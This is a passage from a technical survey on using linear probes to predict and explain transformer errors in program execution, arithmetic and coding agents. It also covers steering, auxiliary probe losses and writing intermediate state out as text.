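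To add one to a binary number, the model copies the unchanged beginning of the number, writes a 1 and fills the rest with 0s. For 1011, it copies the first 1, writes a 1 and adds two 0s, which correctly gives 1100. The method needs a 0 to turn into a 1. A number such as 111 has none, and the correct answer, 1000, is one digit longer. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on numbers that consist only of 1s, and it failed on all of them.

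The paper reports that its reconstruction correctly predicts 91% of the failures. This means that in 91% of all failures, the answer was one zero short, as this flaw implies. The figure doesn't measure how often predicted failures occurred. Models trained with a lower learning rate also followed the method less closely, so a reconstruction may apply to only one trained model.

A model can make an error like this without encoding any quantity weakly, because it may carry out the wrong method perfectly. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024) found that transformers with one or two layers can learn a single step of the same function perfectly, which suggests that the difficulty is in combining the steps.

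*Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) found similarly regular errors in a task with two loops. The model receives an odd number n. The first loop replaces n with (3n + 1)/2 until n is even, and the second halves n until it is odd again. Starting from 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, and the second gives 13. The model has to output 13 without writing the intermediate numbers.

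One study trained 56 small transformers, one for each number base from 2 to 57. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in the best bases. Every model was almost always right on some classes of numbers and almost always wrong on the rest. An input's class depends on its last binary digits, which determine how many times each loop in the computation runs. In more than 90% of failures, the model did the arithmetic correctly but for the wrong number of repetitions, usually the largest number it had learned so far.

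The number of repetitions is part of a program's control flow because it determines how often a conditional jump returns to the start of the loop. These errors therefore come mainly from one kind of quantity, as the claim about quantities would predict if the models encode the number of repetitions weakly. Charton and Narayanan inferred the pattern from the models' answers, so it is unknown whether the models encode this number weakly. A probe for it could settle the question, and the researcher would know in advance which inputs fail.

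A reconstruction of a model's computation may reproduce its correct answers but miss its errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, studied circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on a task when the rest of the network receives uninformative inputs. The main task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Four circuits for GPT-2 small agreed with the full model on 97.3–99.5% of its correct answers but on only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The circuits had only two names to choose from, so a circuit that didn't reproduce an error gave the correct answer.

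The missing causes were largely in attention heads that the circuits left out. Adding some of them back to one circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The full model made only 225 errors on the 26,000 test sentences. The cause of an error may be outside the components that normally produce the answer, so a researcher who uses probes to measure encoding strength only in those components could miss it.

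### Four kinds of failure

Whether a weak encoding can predict an error depends on the kind of failure. Failures can be divided into four kinds by what a probe detects when the model errs.

| Failure | What a probe finds on the errors | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No reliable value at any layer or position | Small transformers that don't encode the slope |
| Confused with a neighbour | A definite wrong value with a similar direction | Fatal slips in the taxi model |
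| Present but unused | The correct value, close to the output | Stage 2B errors of Qwen2.5-3B with two keys and 256 filler tokens |
| Lost in copying | The correct value at its source, but not where the model has to output it | Copy errors of the SUBLEQ transformer |

A poor readout should mean that a value is either absent or confused with a neighbour. Researchers can use the split-half test from the login study to distinguish the two. A value that looks absent may still be encoded non-linearly, or the model may not need it.

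If a model encodes the correct value but doesn't use it, a probe for that value won't predict the error. This may have happened in the code-reading runs where the model reached a usable answer and then output something else. A probe for the competing value might do better, since the answer depends on the strength of "banana" relative to "apple".

The SUBLEQ case is the least certain, because nobody has probed that model. Probing each layer could show where the cell's value gets lost. If a probe still found the correct value just before the output, the error would instead count as a failure to use a value that was present.

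One error can also fit more than one description. In a silent slip, the correct intersection is present, but interference from its neighbours causes the illegal move.

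## Can a probe forecast an error without naming the faulty quantity?

A correctness probe is a linear probe trained to predict whether a model's output will be right. Its training labels are "right" and "wrong", not the values of a quantity. In the SUBLEQ example, a probe for program state would predict that mem[a] is 2 or that the machine jumps. A correctness probe would give only the probability that the transformer gets the step wrong, say 30%. The cause might be a weak encoding of the branch outcome, large numbers, or a long program, and the score doesn't distinguish between these.

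Correctness probes can also detect a model's uncertainty. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on vectors taken after a language model read a trivia question but before it started answering. The probes predicted whether the answer would be right. Some models sometimes replied "I don't know", and in those models this reply correlated strongly with the probe's score.

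### Forecasts made before the model writes any code

Di Cicco's probe for Qwen3-4B, described earlier, is a correctness probe. Its AUC is 0.842 after removing the effect of prompt length. The model solved 40.1% of the 444 tasks on its first attempt. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests.

Prompts contain clues other than length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested other models on the same benchmark and compared linear probes with a classifier that uses only which words the task contains. A task counted as solved if at least one of five attempts passed. For two Qwen2.5 code models, the probes reached AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the word classifier. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the word classifier did slightly better, with 0.83 against 0.81.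 Di Cicco reports no such baseline, so much of the 0.842 could come from the wording of the task.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the best classifier based on the prompt. A probe that beats that classifier may still be detecting how difficult the problem is. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) probed 60 models for how hard people find a problem, and on competition mathematics the readout had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the human ratings.

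### Hard problem or bad attempt?

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why a high AUC can't settle this. AUC compares pairs that consist of one right and one wrong attempt. If λ is the share of these pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, then

AUC = λ · AUC within problems + (1 − λ) · AUC between problems

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for any two attempts at that problem, so its AUC within problems is exactly 0.5. If the data contain one attempt per problem, as Di Cicco's do, λ is zero and the AUC measures only how well the probe ranks problems.

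Bulut tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. For each of 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted correctness from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This prediction used nothing from the attempt itself, yet its AUC was 0.873. Bulut then rebuilt a published type of probe that reads a model's vectors after the first four tokens of its reasoning. The probe's AUC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than chance, among attempts at the same problem.

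Di Cicco's probe can't do better than chance at predicting which attempts at a task will fail either, because it reads the vector before the model has generated anything, and that vector is the same for every attempt at the same prompt. It can only estimate how likely this model is to solve the task. That estimate also becomes less useful when the model reasons more afterwards. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

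In a second experiment, Di Cicco gave the model up to four chances to repair its code and tested whether the change in the vector from the failed attempt to the repair indicates success. This could have provided a comparison between attempts at the same task, but the model eventually solved only 20 of the 266 tasks it failed at first, including 14 at the first repair. Fourteen successes are far too few to estimate a direction in a space with 2,560 dimensions, so the result is no evidence for or against such a signal.

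*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did find a signal that helps distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin applied a probe to the model's vectors over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. In 73 test pairs of one right and one wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. It did so for 71% of all 237 such pairs in this set of puzzles, and for 68% of 209 pairs from an earlier set.

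This signal may not come from the logical state of the puzzle. It was strongest where the wrong attempt would state its answer sooner than the right one, so the probe may detect that the model will answer early. A simple classifier given only the words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens also scored 75% on the same 73 pairs. Kirin's test of a related model was inconclusive.

A deterministic program executor processes the same input the same way every time, so researchers can't compare separate attempts at one input. They have to compare different inputs that are equally hard.

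### What an alarm would catch

How useful a probe with an AUC of 0.84 would be as an alarm depends on the threshold and on how common errors are.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and the error scores of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. If the AUC is 0.84, the centres of the curves are 1.41 standard deviations apart. The table shows three possible thresholds.

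| Threshold | Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 right outputs | Share of alarms that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 41 | 45 | 47% |
| Middle | 71 | 180 | 28% |
| Loose | 90 | 405 | 18% |

The middle threshold is a plausible choice if checking an output takes little effort. It catches 71% of the errors but also flags 20% of the correct outputs, so nearly three out of four alarms are false. Of the 749 outputs without an alarm, 29 are wrong, an error rate of about 4%, compared with 10% for all outputs.

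The model fails 60% of Di Cicco's tasks, so with the same curves and threshold, a much larger share of the alarms there would be real, about 84%. For a SUBLEQ transformer that makes one error in 12,000 steps, the alarm would sound about 2,400 times for every error the model makes, and would miss 29% of the errors.

### Coding agents and their future edits

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probed coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run tests over many steps, as they worked on real software. They recorded 22,714 runs by two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on two software repair benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. After each edit, they checked whether the code compiles or parses, whether it passes its tests, whether fewer tests fail than at the start, and whether the agent has broken a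 test that used to pass (a regression). Their linear probes predicted these properties from the vectors. They kept all runs of the same task on one side of the split between training and test data.

The table gives the AUC at the best of five layers.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles or parses | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
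| Passes its tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fewer failing tests | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.50 throughout, so the fitting procedure doesn't explain the results. Probes trained to predict passing tests also worked on the other benchmark without retraining. For Qwen, the best transferred probes scored 0.77 and 0.78, a drop of 0.04 to 0.06.

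Shuffled labels don't rule out shortcuts, however. Before the first edit, an agent can't have reduced the number of failing tests or caused a regression, so both labels are always "no". A probe could therefore score above chance by detecting whether the agent has started editing, or whether the task is hard. Silva and colleagues report no baseline for either shortcut. The probe for compiling may also be detecting the programming language, since SWE-Bench Pro mixes several. On that benchmark, it does almost as well after the first layer (0.76 for Laguna) as at its best layer, and it doesn't transfer.

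Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict a property the program would have a given number of steps later. For Laguna, the AUC for predicting whether the program would pass tests fell from about 0.77 at the current step to 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on SWE-Bench Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-Bench Pro. They use the term "latent programming horizon" for how far ahead the probes can predict these properties.

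These forecasts probably don't require the model to plan. The label stays the same until the next edit, and the median run has 52 steps but only two edits. The program is therefore often unchanged 25 steps later, so a probe that reads its current state will also predict its future state. A fairer test would include only cases where the agent makes an edit in between, and compare the probe with a prediction that nothing changes.

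### Reading both the model's answer and the true one

In arithmetic, an error detector can combine the two kinds of probe. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, three-digit addition problems and probed the vector at the equals sign. One probe predicts the first digit the model will write, and another predicts the correct first digit. The detector reports an error if they disagree.

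Both probes were right more than 90% of the time in the last layers when they had a separate direction for each digit. A regression along a single direction failed, as expected if the model places the digits on a circle. The model got about half of the test sums wrong. Even if all the second probe's mistakes fell on those sums, it must have recovered the true digit in at least 80% of them, so here too the correct value is often present but unused.

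The probe might be doing the addition itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues probed layer 5 for the digits of the two operands and recovered them with 88–100% accuracy. Probes could recover the digit of the sum only from much later layers, which suggests these probes depend on the model's computation in the layers between.

Comparing two probes also has an advantage over a single linear correctness probe, because the comparison is non-linear. Whether two digits differ is a many-valued version of exclusive-or, so a linear probe can't compute it from a vector that encodes the two digits separately.

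Sun and colleagues' detectors were over 90% accurate, and about 85% accurate when applied without retraining to the additions inside written solutions to word problems. But these test sets contained roughly as many errors as correct sums. In ordinary use, Gemma gets only 1.04% of the sums wrong. At that rate, if a detector were right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect sums, only about 9% of the sums it flagged would be wrong.

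### From the digit to the carry

The two-probe detector identifies which digit is wrong but not the cause of the error. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traced Qwen3-4B's errors back to the carry. The model added three ten-digit numbers, and probes read the last layer's vector just before the model wrote a digit in the middle of the sum. The probes recovered the last digit of the column's own sum with 98.6% accuracy, the carry with 96.8% and the correct digit with 94.9%. A probe on the same layer that predicted whether the model's digit would be correct reached only 82.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

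Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous number and rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 14 and the units digits to 11. The tens and units together contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, which rounds down to a carry of 1 and makes the hundreds digit 6. Wen and colleagues fitted a random error to the model's mistakes and found a standard deviation of 0.05. With an error of that size, the carry is almost never wrong when the true value is 1.51, but it is wrong 34% of the time when the true value is 0.98. The model's errors do cluster where the true value is near a whole number, just as errors in a branch outcome should cluster where the difference is close to zero.

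To compare the two sources of error, Wen and colleagues rebuilt each digit from the probes' estimates of the column sum and the carry. The rebuilt digit was correct 86.7% of the time. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while substituting the true column sum raised it to only 90.5%. They conclude that the carry is the main bottleneck. Part of the difference comes from their choice of probe, since the regression they used here recovers the carry less accurately (92.1%) than a probe with one direction per value.

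This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking an error forecast to a weakly encoded quantity. But the distance to the nearest whole number depends only on the numbers being added, so one could forecast many of these errors from the input alone.

### Linking a forecast to program state

Suppose a correctness probe on a SUBLEQ transformer beats every baseline computed from the input, and a researcher suspects that the model encodes the branch outcome weakly. If the suspicion is right, the margin of a probe for the branch outcome should predict the same errors. If adding the correctness probe to that margin doesn't improve the prediction, the two probably rely on the same information. The comparison should use steps of equal difficulty, for example only those where the subtraction gives exactly 1.

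Checking which error the model makes is a stricter test. In the instruction worked through at the beginning, the machine jumps to address 6 instead of continuing at 3. If the model confuses the two branches, it should write 3 as the next program counter and still put the correct −1 in cell 4. If the error came only from general difficulty, there would be no reason to expect 3 rather than any other wrong address.

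Finally, the researcher could strengthen the encoding of the branch outcome while keeping the input the same. If the forecast depends on that encoding and the encoding causes the errors, both the predicted and the actual error rate should fall. If only the predicted rate falls, the forecast depends on the encoding but the errors have another cause. The equivalent experiment for coding agents would change the vector and observe the next edit, which Silva and colleagues leave to future work.

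## Does strengthening the encoding, or writing the state out, reduce errors?

If weak encodings cause errors, strengthening them should make a model more accurate. In the taxi model, adding the correct intersection's direction after every move prevented about two-thirds of the failures. Other researchers have shifted a model's activations in one fixed direction, trained a model to encode a quantity more strongly, or had it write its state out as text so that no single vector has to hold the whole state.

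### A fixed push away from failure

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers to medical questions by steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model writes. The model reasoned in writing before choosing an answer. Liu sampled ten responses per question and classed a wrong response as "overthinking" if at least 60% of the responses to that question were right. About 31% of the wrong responses met this definition.

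A linear probe on the last token of a wrong response distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always answering "other failure". The probe detected only 34% of the overthinking cases, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 62.3%. The abstract mislabels 71.6% as the balanced accuracy. Another probe separated overthinking from correct responses with 81.5% accuracy.

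Liu computed a steering direction by subtracting the average vector of the overthinking responses from that of the correct ones. Adding this direction changed accuracy on 1,273 test questions by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Liu tried 29 configurations, with different layers, strengths and ways of choosing the direction, and none reliably helped. The edits did affect the model's answers, changing 38–56% of them in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail. The same code could steer the model's refusals, so a software fault is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

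Liu attributes this to overlap between the overthinking direction and directions the model needs for reasoning. About 88% of the overthinking direction coincides with a general direction from wrong responses to right ones, and pushing the model along that general direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction from the vectors lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average.

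A simpler explanation is that the steering vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. In SUBLEQ, a direction that separates wrong steps from right ones would also carry no information about whether the machine should jump at a given step. The successful edit in the taxi model instead used the direction for the taxi's actual intersection, which changed with every move.

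Liu's experiments therefore count against the simple repair of finding a direction that marks failures and adding its opposite everywhere. They hardly test whether weakly encoded program state causes errors, because they didn't strengthen the encoding of a quantity the model needed for a particular answer. They also don't rule out small benefits. Liu argues that 29 null results together make an improvement of 2.5 points practically impossible, but the configurations share test questions and many are variants of each other, so they aren't independent evidence.

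Corrections that depend on the input may work better. Liu trained a small non-linear network to compute a different correction for each vector. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points, fixing 140 wrong answers but making 104 right answers wrong. Because so many interventions were tested, this result needs replication. The work also covers only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and neither was executing code.

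### Training a robot model to encode its target

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a large improvement from strengthening a specific quantity. The paper studies world action models, which control a robot by predicting both future video and the robot's actions from camera images and a written instruction. These models often ignore the instruction and repeat what they learned to do in a similar scene. For example, if the training demonstrations always used the red button, the robot may press it even when told to press the green one.

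Ji and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, OpenWAM, on demonstrations that pair the same scene with different instructions. Its success rate in new scenes rose from 11% to 48%. They also trained linear probes to predict whether an image patch belongs to the instructed object or to another candidate. The probes' accuracy, averaged over all layers and nine places within each layer, was 51.5% for the original model and 77.5% for the fine-tuned one, where guessing gives 50%. Success also tended to be more common on instructions where the probes were more accurate, although easy scenes could explain both.

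The next step was to make the probe part of training. Ji and colleagues added linear heads at three layers to predict which parts of the image belong to the instructed object, and minimised

loss on video and actions + 0.25 · loss of the heads

Unlike ordinary probing, this training changes the model's weights. Ji and colleagues trained the heads on recorded images paired with new instructions, without demonstrations of the new actions, and discarded the heads afterward. The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that tests new goals in familiar scenes, and on the original tasks.

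| Model | Does the new task, before → after | Does the old task instead, before → after | Original tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1 → 65.1 | 80.9 → 11.4 | 94.0 → 89.2 |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5 → 74.6 | 60.5 → 12.3 | 96.0 → 96.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3 → 29.8 | 48.1 → 28.9 | 89.0 → 88.2 |

LingBot-VA improved least, and a stronger encoding of the target may have harmed its other skills. In an object-placement test, it reached the right destination slightly more often (20.0%, up from 16.0%), but the share of attempts with a valid grasp fell from 95.2% to 64.4%, and overall success fell slightly.

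Ji and colleagues nevertheless propose that the robot's behavior depends on more than readability, because the instruction competes with habit. Suppose the robot habitually picks object B over object A. Subtracting B's vector from A's gives U + I if the instruction names A and U − I if it names B, where I is the effect of the instruction and U contains both the habit and the objects' difference in appearance.

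Suppose later layers choose A when the dot product of this difference with a fixed direction w is positive. If w · U is −5 and w · I is 2, the result is −3 when the robot is told to pick A and −7 when it is told to pick B, so it picks B either way. If training makes I four times as large, the results are 3 and −13, and the robot follows both instructions. A new probe could read the weak instruction by using a direction orthogonal to U, but the later layers can't switch to that direction because their weights are fixed.

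Measurements in OpenWAM fit this account. At one layer, training with the heads increased the average length of I from 3.4 to 14.1 and barely changed its direction, while U shrank slightly from 26.1 to 22.9. Training therefore seems to have amplified an existing signal.

Two edits made without any training provide causal evidence. On a subset of the tasks, adding 32 times I to the instructed object's vector raised OpenWAM's success rate from 3.8% to 53.0%, and shifting the habit towards the instructed object raised it to 50.8%. These edits matter because the heads also supplied new labelled examples, which might have helped even without a stronger encoding. However, the 32-fold addition is far larger than the fourfold increase from training, so it does not closely imitate training.

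A SUBLEQ transformer could have a similar problem. If most steps don't jump, the model may learn to add three to the program counter by default, and a weakly encoded "branch taken" signal might not override that default. A probe could then read the branch outcome correctly on steps where the model fails to jump.

### Program state as text

A model that writes its state down can look up each value in the text when it needs it. The vectors it computes while writing provide only part of the benefit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* inserted single vectors from written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. An average of 17% of these vectors produced the right answer in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and 28% did in Qwen 2.5 7B.

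*CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, presents Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained partly on records of running Python programs. Each record alternates between a line of code and the values of the local variables, with two dots marking a value that hasn't changed. The model learns to continue these records one step at a time. Operand values appear as text, and the next line chosen shows both the program counter and the branch outcome.

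In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) had the model write complete records for two collections of Python functions. Its final answers were 85.0% correct on CruxEval-O, which has 800 short functions, and 91.4% correct on HumanEval. On CruxEval-O, strings made up 73% of the wrong answers but only 46% of the outputs. In a controlled test, the model made no errors on 70 programs that chained five operations on numbers, lists and other non-string data, but it was right only 25% of the time when the five operations were on strings.

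Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. A hyphen followed by a dot is a single token on its own, but in a longer string the two characters can merge with their neighbours into different tokens. The model then can't find the separator by looking for its usual token. So even a value that is fully written out can be in a form that the model uses badly.

Rahmani also rewrote the programs that the model got wrong so that intermediate results appeared in the record, for example by splitting a nested expression into several assignments. This raised accuracy on CruxEval-O from 85.0% to 90.4%, correcting about 43 of 120 failures. The figure probably overstates the benefit, because Rahmani didn't rewrite the programs that the model got right, and rewriting might have caused errors on some of those.

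Errors in long runs had a different cause. In programs that repeatedly rearranged five variables, the model usually failed by writing the wrong next line, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct lines, the final state was right in 90% of programs after 128 steps. If errors are independent and each one makes the final state wrong, that is about one error in 1,200 steps. These programs contain no jumps, so the model only had to track its position and copy the next line. The weakness was therefore closer to tracking the program counter than to tracking the operand values.

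### Skipping the written steps

Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained language models to imitate a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a program and inspect its variables. Given the code, the current state and a command, the model predicts the resulting state. "Step into" moves to the next line that runs, "step over" skips the inside of a function call, "step return" jumps to the end of the function, and "breakpoint" jumps to a chosen line. The larger model is Code World Model with further training on 50 billion tokens of such data. They trained the smaller models, which have 1.8 billion parameters, from scratch.

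The larger model predicted the next state exactly in more than 90% of cases for all four commands. The models predicted the next line reliably, and most of their errors were in the values of variables, unlike in Rahmani's long runs. The programs may explain the difference. Beck and colleagues used ordinary code, in which lines differ and variables can contain large objects. Rahmani's long programs had five simple variables and many nearly identical lines, which make it easy to lose track of the current line.

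The CruxEval-O results show how much a model gains from writing every step.

| Model | Intermediate states | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | All written out | 85.0% |
| Code World Model | Skipped | 58.1% |
| Neural debugger, 32 billion | Skipped | 77.9% |
| Neural debugger, 32 billion, with the return line in the prompt | Skipped | 83.2% |
| Neural debugger, 1.8 billion, with the return line in the prompt | Skipped | 57.7% |

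The original model scores about 27 points higher when it writes out the states, although the two scores come from different evaluations. Further training on jumps closes most of this gap, so for short functions a model can learn to do internally much of what it would otherwise write out.

Beck and colleagues also varied how many intermediate states the prompt contained. Accuracy fell as the models had to skip a larger share of the run, and it fell faster for the small model. The states in these prompts were correct, so this test measures the benefit of a reliable record. A model that writes its own record can introduce errors into it.

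### One small rewrite at a time

Xu and colleagues' transformer, which made no errors in testing, has much less to do at each step. Its input contains the program, the current variable values, pending changes to memory and the unfinished function calls. At each step, it either looks up one item or applies one rewriting rule. For example, to execute "if e₁ then e₂ else e₃", it replaces the expression with e₂ when the value of e₁ is "true". That value is already in the text, so the model doesn't have to work out the condition and choose the branch in the same pass.

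Arithmetic also consists of small steps, because the language, MicroPy, has no built-in addition. Programs represent numbers as lists of bits and process the bits one at a time. Adding two numbers of up to ten bits can take 2,365 steps, and multiplying them can take 7,552. By contrast, a SUBLEQ transformer has to subtract whole numbers in a single pass.

These records would soon become too long for the model's window of 4,096 tokens. To prevent this, a method called PENCIL uses ordinary software to delete the steps of each completed calculation and keep only the result. The amount of text then depends on how much the program has to remember at once, not on how long it has run. The model trained on programs of at most 128 steps but executed programs about 60 times as long.

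As with the SUBLEQ transformer, a perfect score doesn't rule out rare errors. After about 225,000 correct steps, the error rate could still be as high as one in 75,000. At that rate, about a tenth of runs as long as the longest one would contain an error. It is also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from writing the state out. The training data was chosen to cover rare combinations of operations, which may also have helped, and the comparison with an ordinary record, where nothing is deleted, looks at length but not at the model's accuracy.

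### A loss on the hidden state

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how often a transformer needs its state written out. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on records of 64 commands that rearrange five variables, with print statements that reveal part of the state. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell rapidly as the interval between prints grew from one command to four. When a command could rearrange all five, the model didn't learn the task if any prints were missing.

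Printing the state gives the model text to read later and a correct answer to train on. Printing it less often provides less of both. The correct answers may matter a great deal, since Li and colleagues' transformers learned to track long sequences of rearrangements when they had to give the order after each one. An auxiliary loss like the one for the robot models would supply correct answers for the hidden state without adding text to the input.

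Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, tried strengthening the encoding in a recurrent network trained on a version of the game Flappy Bird. The network received only the distances to nearby obstacles and had to predict its next input. Adding the error of a linear readout of the bird's height, speed and angle to the loss improved these predictions about as much as doubling the size of the network. It also made other features of the game easier to read out, although they weren't part of the loss.

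The closest experiment on program execution is *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*, which trains a network on the correct operation and register values at every step. It reports that the execution path can no longer be inspected when the loss on the operation is removed. This result concerns readability rather than errors, and in the main test the instruction already names the operation. An extension to a standard instruction set includes a loss on whether a branch is taken, but the network is small, has no attention, and receives the true branch outcome as an input.

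Nobody seems to have published an experiment that adds a loss on the program counter, operand values or branch outcome to a program-executing transformer and compares error rates. dimitrisp's hundredfold weighting applied only to outputs. Such an experiment would need a transformer that makes enough errors for an improvement to be visible. Belay's answer-only transformers made no errors, even though the best probe on one of them recovered the intermediate value z₂ only 23.8% of the time.

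To run the missing experiment, a researcher could train pairs of SUBLEQ transformers from the same starting weights and on the same data. One model in each pair would have linear heads in its middle layers that predict the branch outcome, while the other would have heads that predict a quantity the step doesn't need. The researcher would then remove all the heads and count wrong jumps, wrong results and copy errors separately. If a weakly encoded branch outcome causes wrong jumps, the first model should make fewer of them than the second, but about as many copy errors.
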